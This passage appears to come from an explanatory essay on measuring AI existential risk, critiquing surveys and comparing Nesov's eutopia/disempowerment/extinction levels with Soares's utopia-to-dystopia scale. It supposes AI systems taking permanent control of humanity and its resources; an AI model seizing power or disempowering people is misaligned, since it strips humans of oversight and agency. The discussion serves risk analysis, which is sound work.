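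Some newer surveys use thresholds that don't match either idea. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. This outcome has the advantage of being observable, but humanity could recover from it, and the Solar System case wouldn't count because nobody dies in it. In a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a "major risk" to humanity within five years, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, and "major risk" is vague.

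A better survey would ask for separate probabilities that AI kills everyone, that it takes permanent control and people live badly, and that it takes permanent control and people live well. It could also ask whether respondents expect the AI to do anything worthwhile with the resources it takes. Researchers could then add up the probabilities of whichever outcomes they count as existential catastrophes.

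### Scales instead of a single line

Nesov proposes sorting outcomes into eutopia, disempowerment and extinction, instead of just doom and safety. He thinks arguments go wrong when people merge disempowerment with either of the other two. Someone who expects a comfortable life under AI may dismiss a warning about extinction, even if the same reasoning makes a permanent loss of power very likely. People who already feel powerless but reasonably content may not see how disempowerment differs from eutopia.

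Nesov distinguishes eutopia from permanent disempowerment by whether humans can keep growing. In his eutopia, anyone who wants to can become far more capable, at their own pace and under their own direction, with no fixed limit on how much they eventually matter. People who prefer to stay as they are keep enough resources to live well. Under disempowerment, AI systems might let people become more intelligent, but only in roles that are "purely ornamental". This standard is more demanding than comfort. It is also a reply to the comparison with Liechtenstein, because Liechtenstein's citizens can move abroad and become scientists or presidents elsewhere.

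His middle level is very wide, however. It includes both the Solar System case and a few thousand people living in a shelter under a ruined atmosphere, so knowing only that humanity would be "disempowered" isn't enough to judge how bad the outcome would be.

Soares published a finer scale in 2022, running from strong utopia to strong dystopia. It ranks futures by their total value, whereas Nesov's levels describe the position of humans, so the same world can rate very differently on the two. The Solar System case is disempowerment for Nesov whether the AI systems fill the galaxies with joyful, varied lives or with unconscious machinery. On Soares's scale, the first future could rank high, but the second is barely better than an empty universe, because one happy solar system adds so little to the total.
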